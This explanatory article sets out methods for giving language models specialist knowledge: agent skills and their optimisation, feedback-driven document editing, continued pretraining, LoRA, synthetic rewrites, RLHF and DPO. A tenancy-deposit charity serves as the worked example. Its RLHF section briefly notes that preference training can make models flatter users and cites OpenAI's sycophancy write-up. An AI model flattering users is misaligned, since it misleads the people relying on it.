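1. *Take the end date from the tenancy agreement, not from the tenant's letter.*
2. *Find out when the landlord received the last key from any tenant on the agreement. If you cannot, write to ask, and give no deadline.*
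3. *Run the date script with both dates. The deadline can never be earlier than 14 days after the tenancy ended.*
4. *Do not use this skill if the landlord has already returned part of the deposit. Pass the letter to a lawyer.*

The script adds 14 days to the later of the two dates, which prevents arithmetic mistakes. The second sentence of step 3 lets the agent catch a mistyped date that produces an impossibly early deadline, and step 4 marks where the procedure stops applying. A worked example with two flatmates could go in a separate file.

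### Skills that agents write for themselves

Experts need time to write skills, so it would be convenient if agents could write their own. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from an earlier version of SkillsBench in which this gave almost no benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of the time with no skills, 32.0% with skills it had written from its own knowledge, and 43.6% with curated ones.

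In the latest version, Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three combinations of model and harness, and pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any skills. In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined with two of the harnesses, the agent never opened the skills written for it. With the third, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task. When agents did use the skills, they could follow a confidently stated mistake. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's estimate of the object's mass was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading, so this is not a clear example of a mistake.

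The charity's agent could not put the key exception into a skill this way. It would need either a lawyer or some sign that its dates were wrong.

### Skills improved through trial and error

Tao and colleagues gave their system that kind of sign. One agent attempts practice tasks with a draft skill. A second agent, running on the same model, reads the record of the attempts, works out why some failed, revises the skill and tests the revision. A separate reviewer rejects revisions that make no substantive change or that the first agent never opens. The system can try up to four revisions per skill. Its instructions for this process are also a skill, which it had earlier improved in the same way.

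The researchers compared the results with other kinds of skill on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the agent itself | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Made with an automated version of Anthropic's skill-writing tool | 48.0% |
| Optimised by SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Optimised by Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
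| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Optimised by Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from Li and colleagues, because Tao and colleagues counted a run as passed if it received any positive reward.

The optimiser had information that an expert writing a skill would normally lack. It could read every action the agent took on the practice tasks, along with their test code and reference solutions, and it received a score for each revision on a set of validation tasks. The practice tasks also closely resembled the real ones. Zhang and colleagues, who released the practice tasks, had changed the data and file names but kept the format of the tests and the expected output. Contributors to SkillsBench, by contrast, were supposed to draw on prior experience and write skills that covered a whole class of problems, and automatic checks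 rejected skills that gave away a task's solution.

The optimiser had practised on tasks similar to the test tasks, with access to their reference solutions. In one task, the agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene as files. With the first skill, the agent failed because it put some parts in the wrong group and ignored their position in the scene. The optimiser found the correct rules in the reference solution and added a script that followed them, and the agent then passed all five test runs. A human expert might know those rules but not realise that the agent needed them.

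The study did not give a human expert the same records, test code and four attempts, so it is not a fair test of human expertise. Its comparison supports the narrower conclusion that feedback from real runs can improve a skill by more than having a specialist, rather than a model, write it once. The lead over human-curated skills is modest, at 18 runs out of 415, and Tao and colleagues give no confidence interval. They also do not explain how the validation tasks used to choose between revisions differ from the final test tasks. If the two overlapped, the score would be too high.

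Much of the lead also comes from the five maths tasks, where the optimised skills scored 92.0% and the human-curated ones 40.0%. Without those tasks, the overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.3. Human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). The optimised skills still led overall by 5.3 points with another model and 3.6 points with another harness.

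Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with SkillEvolver. It beat human-curated skills on 24 tasks, lost on 21 and tied on 38, and they say it typically lost on tasks with highly specialised languages or conventions. In one failure that is particularly relevant to a legal charity, SkillEvolver practised on a medical intake form and learned to leave a box empty if the case description didn't mention it. The real task was a California small claims form, on which some boxes need an explicit "no". The agent completed the form correctly in all four attempts without the skill, but failed all five attempts with it. A second round of practice on the medical form strengthened the wrong rule.

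The charity could combine the two approaches by having its lawyers write the deposit skill and an optimiser test it on old letters, using the lawyers' dates as the correct answers. The letters would have to include late keys and shared tenancies, or the optimiser might delete the steps for those cases as unnecessary. A lawyer should review each proposed change. But Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a reward that a program can compute reliably, which is possible for a date but not for the tone of a letter.

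### Using corrections to repair the documents

Some errors come from the documents themselves. If the charity's website omits the key exception, even a perfect search will return incomplete advice. STACKFEED, the system built by Gupta and colleagues, uses corrections of wrong answers to edit the documents behind them. *STACKFEED* (Kirtania, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later appeared in the industry track of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but the results below come from the 2024 preprint.

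The process starts with a set of questions, the system's answers and the correct answers, with an expert's explanation if available. For each wrong answer, a language model called the critic identifies which of the retrieved documents were responsible and describes what is wrong with them. It then groups its comments, so that ten comments about the same omission become one instruction. Each document has its own editing agent, which can change, add or delete a chunk. The system answers the questions again with the edited documents, and searches several alternative sets of edits for the one that gives the most correct answers.

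Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two little-used programming languages with incomplete documentation, two programming libraries that had been altered and no longer matched their documentation, and news questions whose answers had changed. They compared it with a simpler method that edits each document independently.

| Test | Original documents | Independent editing | STACKFEED |
|---|---|---|---|
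| Ring (language) | 30.8% | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Pony (language) | 30.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| SciPy (altered library) | 52.0% | 53.4% | 59.4% |
| TensorFlow (altered library) | 28.9% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| News | 26.3% | 28.8% | 37.3% |

STACKFEED came first on all five, although the tests were small, with 26 to 98 questions each. It was less successful at absorbing corrections. After the edits to the Pony documentation, the system still answered only about 10% of the questions that had prompted them. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the search often failed to find the edited text.

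The "expert feedback" also didn't come from experts in most of these tests. In the four programming tests it came from running the code, and was typically a compiler's error messages. Lawyers can explain why an answer is wrong, which a compiler may not do, but they are also less consistent and can be mistaken. The study therefore shows that precise, automatic error reports can improve documentation, but doesn't show how well the method would work with lawyers' comments.

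Editing can also damage a document. An LLM judge scored each set of edits from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the original document, and the news edits scored 1. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an article about a king's coronation, which stops making sense if someone adds his successor's coronation. The charity should leave tribunal decisions and statutes unchanged and put corrections in its own guidance, with a link to the source. A lawyer should approve each edit.

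### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

When a draft gives the wrong deadline, the charity should look at what the model received before changing anything.

If the correct passage exists but wasn't in the context, the search failed. The lawyer can fix this by adding the tenant's wording to the passage, joining the passage to the rule it qualifies, or including it with every deposit letter. If no document contains the correct rule, somebody has to write it.

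The context may also contain contradictory passages, such as the website's 14-day rule and the lawyers' note about keys. The model may then follow whichever seems more relevant. Telling the model to follow the lawyers' note would resolve this, but correcting the website is better because tenants read it too. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research in which editing a document collection directly worked better than adding new documents alongside outdated ones.

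Outdated text needs more care, because it may still be correct for some people. Suppose the deadline in the invented law changes from 14 to 21 days for tenancies that end after 1 July. Deleting the 14-day rule would give the wrong deadline to a tenant who left in June and asks about it in August. Each version should list the dates it covers, and the system should choose the version that applies to the date the tenancy ended, not the newest one. Someone also has to be responsible for checking each passage, because a search ranks an expired rule as highly as a current one.

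Finally, the model may have had the right instructions but not followed them. With a skill, the first thing to check is whether the agent opened it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' planning tasks, the instructions were correct but the agent kept failing because it never loaded them. Rewriting only the skill's description raised the pass rate from zero to five out of five. In a factory scheduling task, the agent couldn't tell which script to run first, and moving the main script to the top of the skill raised the pass rate from 20% to 100%.

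If the agent opens the deposit skill and still skips the question about keys, another paragraph on why keys matter is unlikely to help much. The charity could make the date script require a date for the last key, so that the agent has to look for that date before it can get a deadline from the script.

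## Training expert knowledge into the model

The charity's date script only helps if the agent has the deposit skill and opens it. Training could instead store the rule in the model's weights, so the model applies it without reading it first. Each letter would then need less context, and getting the deadline right would no longer depend on a search finding the right passage. But somebody has to prepare a lot of training text, and the rule becomes much harder to change.

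### Three ways to change the weights

*Continued pretraining* repeats the first stage of a model's training on a smaller set of specialist text. At each token, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the lawyers wrote "key" where the model gave that word a probability of 0.05, the word adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. At a probability of 0.6, it would add only 0.5. The method needs only text, so the charity could use its 400 pages of guidance unchanged. But the loss counts every token equally, as Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. A token in a stock phrase therefore gets the same weight as a token giving the number of days.

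*Fine-tuning on questions and answers* usually calculates the loss only on the answer. For example, the question might be when a deposit is due if the tenancy ended on 1 March and the landlord got the last key on 10 March, and the answer would be 24 March. Somebody has to write these pairs or check ones that a model wrote, and the model is trained only on the kinds of question they include.

*Knowledge editing* changes one fact at a time. Some methods find the part of the model that recalls a fact about a subject, then alter the weights there so that the subject produces a different answer. This needs no collection of documents and leaves most weights alone, but the fact has to fit a simple pattern, such as "the capital of France is Paris". *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that doesn't fit,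 a news headline reporting that supporters of Ukraine's incursion into Russia expect it to provide leverage in future peace talks. The key exception doesn't fit either, because the deadline depends on a condition and two dates.

### Low-rank adaptation

A model keeps its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, contains about 16.8 million of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves this matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

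W′ = W + B × A

At rank 16, B is a 4,096 by 16 matrix and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original matrix. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so training can still shift every weight. But it can only make changes that combine 16 patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change each weight independently.

According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), LoRA trains 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning, with a small loss in quality. A variant that also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each can fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics card. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for both continued pretraining and question-and-answer training, but the model still needs suitable text to learn from.

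### Why one statement of a fact is often not enough

Training a model on one sentence makes that wording more likely, but the model may not connect it to other wordings. A model that can complete a sentence about the deadline linked to returning keys may still give the wrong deadline to a tenant who writes "I dropped the fob off last Tuesday". Abonizio and colleagues cite research in which models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A". A well-known fact appears on the web in many wordings, which gives a model varied examples to learn from, but a charity's guidance may state its most important rule only once.

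Abonizio and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B, whose original training data ended in 2022, on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024. Continued pretraining on the articles alone improved its answers only modestly. They then added up to 40 rounds of rewrites, including simple, encyclopaedic and terse versions and questions and answers. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of rewrites and ended close to that of a system that retrieved the best-matching article.

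In *SPA* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-7B write new texts based on 200 Wikipedia passages, including case studies, discussions and explanations in a teacher's style. They then trained the same model on these texts and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages.

| Synthetic texts per passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| 5 | 58.2% |
| 27 | 70.7% |
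| 3,200 | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the context | 91.4% |

After training on rewrites totaling about 4,000 times the length of the original passages, the model did as well from memory as it had when given the passage. Combining the researchers' seven kinds of rewriting gave a score of 87.7%, compared with 79.0% to 85.5% for each kind alone with the same amount of text. Long documents were harder. A different model improved only from 39.3% to 57.0% on questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens, even with 350 times the original text.

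Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that training on rewritten documents and training on practice questions have partly different effects. They suggest that a model learns facts mainly from the documents and learns to recall and use them from questions with explained answers. In support of this, practice questions about medical records improved a model's answers about unrelated fiction. An equal mix of documents and questions about the fiction itself worked best.

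They also estimated that to match retrieval on these stories, a model with 14 billion weights would need 102 times as much synthetic text as original text. The multiple rises to 142 for a model with 8 billion weights and 813 for one with 1.7 billion. These figures are approximate because the researchers extrapolated them from curves fitted to smaller training runs. Computation may not be the main obstacle, since they estimated their largest run at 18.5 hours on one high-end chip. That estimate assumes the chip always works at its theoretical maximum, so a real run would take longer.

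Checking the text would be a bigger problem for the charity. If its 400 pages contain 200,000 words, 142 times as much would be about 28 million words, too many for its lawyers to read. A model that rewrites the deposit rule may drop the key exception in some versions, and training would then teach the mistake. The charity could reduce this risk by inventing tenancies with different end dates and key dates, calculating each deadline with its date script, and having a model write letters based on them. The lawyers could then read a random sample.

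More specialist text doesn't guarantee better answers. Nie and colleagues trained three small models on legal documents, on bar exam questions, or on both in turn. Of the nine resulting models, seven scored lower than the original, one scored the same and one scored higher. The test had only 117 questions, so some of the drops amount to one or two answers, but the largest was seven. The researchers' own method, which trains a model to match the answers it gives when it has the relevant passages, did best with all three models, but its highest score was only 41.9%.

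### Training compared with retrieval

Han and colleagues compared training knowledge into a model with using a strong retrieval system, which ranked 128 passages for each question and gave the model the best eight. They tested two models with 8 billion weights each on three sets of documents: fictional stories, long medical records and company financial reports. The documents were specialised, but the test did not focus on recent events. The story and medical questions were multiple choice, and the financial questions asked for a written answer.

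| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, but by only 1.6 points on average over all six. Combining the two scored highest in all six and beat retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 points. The comparison may overstate the benefit of training, because the trained models had practised answering and explaining thousands of questions and the models in the retrieval system had not. Practice on unrelated documents also helped, so some of the gain probably comes from better question answering in general.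 A fairer test would give the retrieval system's model the same practice.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), by Yang, Song and colleagues, found a different pattern for recent events. They wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after their three models' training data ended. Each question required combining several facts, and guessing would get 25% right.

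| Model | No added knowledge | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both used the same short passages. A model could therefore have practised on almost the same question it was tested on, which makes the last column less decisive than it looks. The fine-tuned models also had an extra component that could only choose among the four options, so it would be no use for tasks such as writing a letter.

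The weak result for continued pretraining may be partly due to the set-up. The researchers used LoRA at rank 16 and trained on the original articles 20 times, without adding reworded versions. They split the articles into pieces of 1,000 tokens, but their general settings cut training text off after 300. If that limit applied here, training left out more than half of the material. The result is better evidence against repeating the same wording than against continued pretraining with varied synthetic text.

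Private notes are closer to the charity's situation, but evidence on them is limited. *CRMA* (2026) ran a small pilot comparing a fine-tuned model of 1.1 billion weights with a retrieval system that used a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model did better on questions that required an inference from someone's notes. This suggests that retrieval isn't always the better choice for private text, though the pilot was too small to show when fine-tuning would be better.

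A model may have learned a fact in training and still need to retrieve the text to use it. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and then let them retrieve either new text or text from their own training data. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, retrieving training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text, measured by the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

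These results favour a combination when the documents are long and change slowly, and when questions about them draw on several parts. The gain was largest on medical records, which fit this description. Training would probably add little for one short rule that the charity can include with every deposit letter.

### Forgetting and false answers

Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the more unfamiliar facts a fine-tuning set contained, the more a model hallucinated (gave false answers). *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect and cites other studies that found it in longer answers and in instruction data.

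The follow-up paper *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explains more about the cause. The researchers asked a model each question several times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. The figures below are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights.

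| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | Not applicable | 95.8% |
| Both kinds, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both kinds, attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Both kinds, with self-distillation | About 93% or more | About 91% |

Learning the question format did no lasting harm, but accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93% as the model learned the unknown facts. Training only the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, avoided most of this drop but taught the model almost no new facts. This method would suit a charity that wants to change only the style of its letters.

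Self-distillation kept most of the old knowledge and still taught the new facts. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one round of training on known facts. They then continued training on both kinds, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's:

Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference from the saved copy

They set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1. LoRA and the other methods that restrict changes to the weights did much less to protect old facts, leaving accuracy between 78% and 84%, so even a small update can evidently cause a lot of forgetting.

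The main cause of forgetting seems to be interference between similar facts. After the model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the facts used random codes instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. If the same applies to law, training on the charity's 14-day rule could cause mistakes about related rules, such as the notice period for a rent increase. The charity's tests should therefore include housing questions that the training didn't cover.

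These experiments counted wrong answers but didn't measure how confident those answers sounded. If every training example gives a firm answer, the model may learn to give one even when it lacks the facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which models responded to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples had responded to unfamiliar questions. The charity should therefore include letters that don't mention keys in its training examples, with replies that ask about the keys instead of giving a date.

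Tests of general ability can miss this kind of damage. Abonizio and colleagues used seven general tests, mostly of common sense and school science. Average scores rose after a little training and fell only as the amount of text increased. They suspect that the test format caused the early rise. Han and colleagues made general web text 10% of their training data to limit forgetting, but did not study forgetting in detail.

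### Removing or tracing a fact

The charity can stop the search from finding a passage by deleting it from its document collection, but deleting the passage from the training files does not change a model that has already learned from it. Singh and colleagues describe knowledge in a model's weights as expensive to update and hard to trace to its source.

Suppose the invented deadline changes to 21 days after the charity has trained a model on thousands of letters that say 14. Knowledge editing might change the answer to "How long does a landlord have?" without changing the dates the model works out for individual tenants. New training examples would have to outweigh the old ones, yet the model would still need the 14-day rule for earlier tenancies. The safest correction is to retrain the original model on corrected text. LoRA makes this easier because the charity can discard the added matrices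 and keep the original weights. But the charity can't remove only the deposit rule if the same matrices also hold what the model learned about repairs.

Mistakes in a trained model are difficult to trace for similar reasons. With retrieval, a caseworker can open the retrieved passage and compare it with the draft. If a trained model writes "according to our guidance", the claim may still have come from somewhere else. A model trained on old letters might also repeat a tenant's name or circumstances. The charity should remove personal details before training, since it may not be able to remove them afterwards.

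### General models against specialised ones

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that use more computation repeatedly outperform systems into which AI researchers have built human knowledge. Chess and Go were among his examples. If he is right, an organisation that spends months training a specialised model may find that the next general model is better.

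BloombergGPT is often cited as a cautionary example. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced this 50-billion-weight model, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. It did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size, but GPT-4 came out the same month and later beat it on several of those tasks.

Recent results are mixed. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians beat the later general model GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra then overtook it. This fits Sutton's argument, although the clinicians' version may have scored well because of its tools or instructions rather than specialised training. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of grading chemistry answers, a small fine-tuned model beat Gemini 3 Flash. The task was narrow, and the smaller model could learn from many answers that people had already graded.

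Specialised training has a clearer advantage when the general model has never seen the information. Tang and colleagues cite EntiGraph, an earlier synthetic-text method. A model of 8 billion weights that learned a small collection of documents through this method answered questions about them better than GPT-4 did. Newer general models would face the same difficulty with documents that were never public. A model can't use more computation to find out which day a landlord received a key, or to learn of an exception that lawyers learned at hearings and nobody published. Public data also can't include events that happen after it was collected.

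This answers the claim that general models make expert knowledge unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the knowledge should be trained into the weights. The charity could instead put the key exception in a general model's context and benefit from both the model and the expert knowledge. Better general models may also make training more efficient, since the larger models in Han and colleagues' study needed less synthetic text.

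The written rule has another advantage when models improve quickly. The charity can give the rule to a new model on the day the model comes out and test it on the same past letters. LoRA matrices fit only the model they were trained with, so the charity would have to repeat the training for the new model before testing it.

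## Training on human preferences and edits

Training on expert text requires somebody to write or check it, but the charity's lawyers may find it quicker to read two drafts and pick the one they would rather send. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices like this to change a model's weights. It has made language models much better at following instructions, but it can also make them flatter their users.

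### From choices to a reward

RLHF usually has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers fine-tune the model on these demonstrations.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the best one or rank them all.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, altered to produce a single number instead of text.
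4. Developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the scores. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model is necessary because the last step produces far more answers than people could read. To use invented numbers, the lawyers might compare 2,000 pairs of drafts, and the reward model could then score hundreds of thousands of new ones.

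To learn from choices, the reward model needs a formula that connects them with scores. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose one draft includes a question about when the landlord got the last key back and has a reward of 1.2, while another gives the wrong deadline and has a reward of 0.2. The formula gives 3.320 ÷ (3.320 + 1.221) = 0.731, so the reward model predicts a 73.1% chance that a lawyer will prefer the first draft. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if she does, and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if she prefers the second. Training lowers the average loss, so the reward model's weights change most in response to choices it predicted badly.

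The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of −8.8 and −9.8 would also give 73.1%, so a reward doesn't show whether a draft is good enough to send.

### The penalty for drifting

In the fourth step, training tries to maximise this quantity:

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))

Here x is a tenant's letter, y is a draft the model writes in reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that draft. The current model gives the draft probability π(y | x), and the starting model gives it probability π_ref(y | x). The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Its average over the current model's drafts is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. If a draft has become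 20 times as likely as it was at the start, its log-ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.3.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the language model's answers close to those. The penalty also preserves variety, since a model trained only to maximize reward could end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

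This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training takes the starting model's answers and reweights them by reward. Suppose the starting model asks about keys in 10% of its drafts, with a reward of 1.2, and gives a date at once in the other 90%, with a reward of 0.2. With β at 0.5, the odds of asking rise by a factor of exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, and the model asks in 45% of drafts. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and it asks almost every time.

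### InstructGPT and later practice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test that included spotting harmful output. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a quick way to collect them. The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

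The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 also had examples of good answers in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for predicting its pretraining text well.

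The main evaluation relied on the preferences of the same people who had supplied the training data, which could have biased the result in InstructGPT's favor. However, raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. The reward model predicted the choices of raters it had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, which is about as well as one could expect, since the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

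InstructGPT still made mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question. Its raters were also generalists, not domain experts.

By 2025, developers were combining more sources of feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT's models at the time. OpenAI first trained them on ideal answers written by people and by existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. Developers therefore have to decide how much each signal counts, whereas InstructGPT had a single reward model and its raters made those trade-offs.

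### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires at least two models and a training algorithm that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the exact solution above and rearranged it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the letter and not on the draft, so it is the same for both drafts and cancels out. What remains contains only probabilities that the language model can compute. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

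loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of preferred answer − β × log-ratio of rejected answer)

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose that partway through training, the draft the lawyer preferred has a log-ratio of +2, meaning the model is about 7.4 times as likely to produce it as at the start. The draft she rejected has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the loss is −ln 0.622 = 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start, when both log-ratios were 0.

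Each update raises the probability of the preferred draft and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are strongest for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two drafts' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, even though the preferred draft would be less likely than before training. The charity should therefore check what the model writes as well as whether the loss falls.

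In the original tests, DPO did as well as or better than the usual form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single messages. The models tested had at most 6 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models today. DPO appeals to small organisations because it needs only pairs of answers and ordinary fine-tuning.

### What an edit supplies

A caseworker who corrects a draft before sending it produces training data without extra work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that the edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited letter is better than the draft, so the two form a preference pair for DPO. The edited letter is also a target text that the model can learn to imitate. The third kind is the amount of editing, which training can try to reduce.

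The size of an edit is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the draft. If a caseworker changes "15" to "24" in a 100-word letter, the result is 0.01. If she replaces a 20-word closing with a friendlier one of the same length, it is up to 0.20. This measure is a reasonable guide to how much work the draft caused but, like a score based on shared words, a poor guide to how dangerous the mistake was.

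The three kinds of feedback also differ in how they can use an unedited letter. The letter takes no extra work to collect and can serve as a training target, but it doesn't show a preference for one version over another. Somebody should confirm that the caseworker read it, or training will reinforce any mistakes she missed.

Misra and colleagues tested the idea on summaries and emails. A language model simulated a user who edited drafts to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, which varied with the type of article. A "strong" user corrected everything that broke the preferences, while a "weak" user corrected only some of it. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 to 20,000 edits, then measured how much a strong user changed its next 200 drafts, with less change being better.

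| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

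Imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, as the researchers' theory predicted. A half-corrected summary is a poor example to imitate, but DPO can still learn from it because it is better than the original. DPO was less reliable than the theory suggests, however, and with a strong user's edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetition before measuring the results.

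Adding the two losses together gave the best summaries by a wide margin, but did not help with emails. The last row uses the edit cost to choose a model. For each new task, the system picks the trained model with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α × √(log t ÷ n)

where t is the number of tasks so far, n is how many of them that model has handled, and α controls how readily the system tries models it has used little. This method had the smallest worst-case gap from the best result, but its lead over adding the losses was only 0.159 to 0.161, well within the variation between runs.

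The experiment is good evidence for combining targets and preferences, but its users were all simulated, and they corrected style rather than facts. The researchers also did not run reinforcement learning on the edit cost because it was difficult to implement, so we don't yet know whether this third kind of feedback is useful for training.

A written comment can also become preference data. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 one sentence of feedback and had it write some requests the feedback applied to and similar ones it did not. The model answered the relevant requests, then revised its answers to follow the feedback. DPO trained it to prefer the revisions. On the other requests, the model was trained to keep its original answers. It followed the feedback about as well as a model with the comment in its prompt, and applied it 30% less to requests where it did not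 belong. The charity would need the same safeguard, because a model that had learned to ask about keys might otherwise ask about them when a tenant has a broken boiler.

### What choices cannot teach

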